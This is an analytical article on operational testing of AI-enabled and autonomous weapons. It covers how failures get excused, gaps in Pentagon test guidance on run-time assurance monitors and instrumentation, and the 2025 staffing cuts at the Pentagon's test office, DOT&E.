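Even when the test equipment did cause a failure, the firing is only a missing observation. The missile of 2024 provided no evidence that its upper stages or guidance worked. Excusing failures too readily can also make a weapon look much more reliable. If three of 20 firings fail, the failure rate is no more than 34% with 95% confidence. If analysts attribute all three failures to test equipment and drop them, the limit falls to 16%. Testers can reduce the temptation to excuse failures by writing down before the firing which faults will count as "no test",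 and by applying the same rules to successes that the equipment may have helped produce.

### What Pentagon guidance asks for

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the Department of Defense's rules for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, including weapons. It does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, though the department plans to extend it to them when test procedures mature. Developers often use reinforcement learning for agents like those on the X-62A, so the manual excludes some of the software that most needs such procedures.

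It requires testers to evaluate an AI model as part of the complete system, including how the model interacts with other components and with people. If engineers compress or convert the model to run on a different computer, testers must consider the effects, because the version in the weapon may not behave exactly like the one in the laboratory. Test plans must record how models and data have changed between versions and define the test infrastructure "with consideration for test range plans and safety".

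The manual's procedures contain nothing more on range safety. They set no rule for added instrumentation, and testers don't have to list the differences between the tested and fielded weapon or justify each one. DOT&E can approve exceptions to the manual, but these are departures from its procedures, not the kind of exceptions White and Tilney have in mind. Under the manual, a programme could describe its watchdog as part of the test infrastructure without explaining what the weapon would do in its absence.

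The manual also offers some support for keeping safeguards in the fielded weapon. It tells testers to support monitoring of fielded systems, for example through automatic alerts, systems that disengage the weapon, and ways to return it to a safer mode. A programme that builds these functions early could use them both on the range and in service, which would narrow the gap between the tested and fielded configurations.

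The Department of Defense's guidebook of September 2025 has more practical advice, but it is not a directive. It covers developmental testing, in which engineers look for faults before the operational test. In it, the department recommends run-time assurance as a "wrapper" around the autonomy that can guide it to a safe condition. The guidebook lists several drawbacks, including the computing power required, the difficulty of defining safe boundaries and the need to verify the monitor itself, but not the loss of evidence when the monitor intervenes. The department also claims that run-time assurance allows broader test coverage of unusual cases "without increased risk". Testers can approach such cases more safely, but they won't see how the weapon handles a case if the monitor takes over first.

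The guidebook's advice on cognitive instrumentation, which records how an autonomous system reaches its decisions, has a similar gap. It lists complexity, expense and an excess of data among the drawbacks, but not the possibility that recording changes the system's timing. In March 2026 DOT&E announced that it would work with industry to build diagnostics into software-based weapons. This could help, because the tested and fielded software will have the same logging if the diagnostics stay on in service.

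DOT&E also announced at the time that it and its partners would overhaul the Pentagon's test policies and manuals, so the requirements may change. An earlier GAO review found that, for the two types of programme that account for most weapons spending, department-wide policies largely omitted several good practices, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development.

### Who checks the argument

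A programme office usually knows best how its tested weapon differs from the fielded one, but it also has the strongest interest in calling those differences harmless. DOT&E is supposed to judge them independently, but the 2025 cuts left it with fewer people to do so.

Sources differ on how many civilian positions the office lost. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Military Times put the starting figure at 126, which fits better with the loss of nearly 100 posts reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). If the office started with 89 civilian positions, it lost about 66% of them at first and was still down by about half after the partial recovery. If it started with 126, those figures are 76% and 64%.

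GAO's table shows that the losses were uneven. The group that covers naval weapons went from 15 positions to 6, then rose to 8. The air warfare group went from 14 to 4 to 6, and the land group from 19 to 4 to 5. The cyber group almost recovered, going from 10 to 5 to 9. Torpedoes, missiles and armed drones are therefore mostly the responsibility of groups that remain well below their former size.

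Reviewers' expertise may matter more than their number when they assess an engineer's claim that added equipment makes no difference. DOT&E staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. Military Times reports that they pointed to gaps in electronic warfare in particular. A reviewer without that background would find it hard to judge whether a telemetry transmitter could disturb a radar-homing missile, or whether a watchdog that worked on a quiet range would work under jamming. Staff access to test data was also disrupted for about two months after a support contract stopped. Without the data, a reviewer can only rely on the programme's account of what a monitor blocked.

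The reorganisation also closed the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Its officials had helped sponsor the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML* (2023), a research project on how to test AI, autonomous systems and systems that keep changing after they enter service.

Many newer weapons may never reach DOT&E. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route that skips some of the usual steps. Staff told GAO that the armed services could use this route to avoid operational testing that the law would otherwise require.

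Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has defended the wider changes by saying that the Pentagon means to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This argument has some merit, because a weapon that reaches troops sooner also provides earlier evidence of how the unmodified version behaves, and DOT&E plans to use data from early service. But if a range safeguard has hidden a fault, the weapon may first operate without that safeguard in early service, with its own side's troops nearby.

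Congress asked DOT&E to report within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act on how the reorganisation had affected its testing work. The office had not submitted the report by May 2026.
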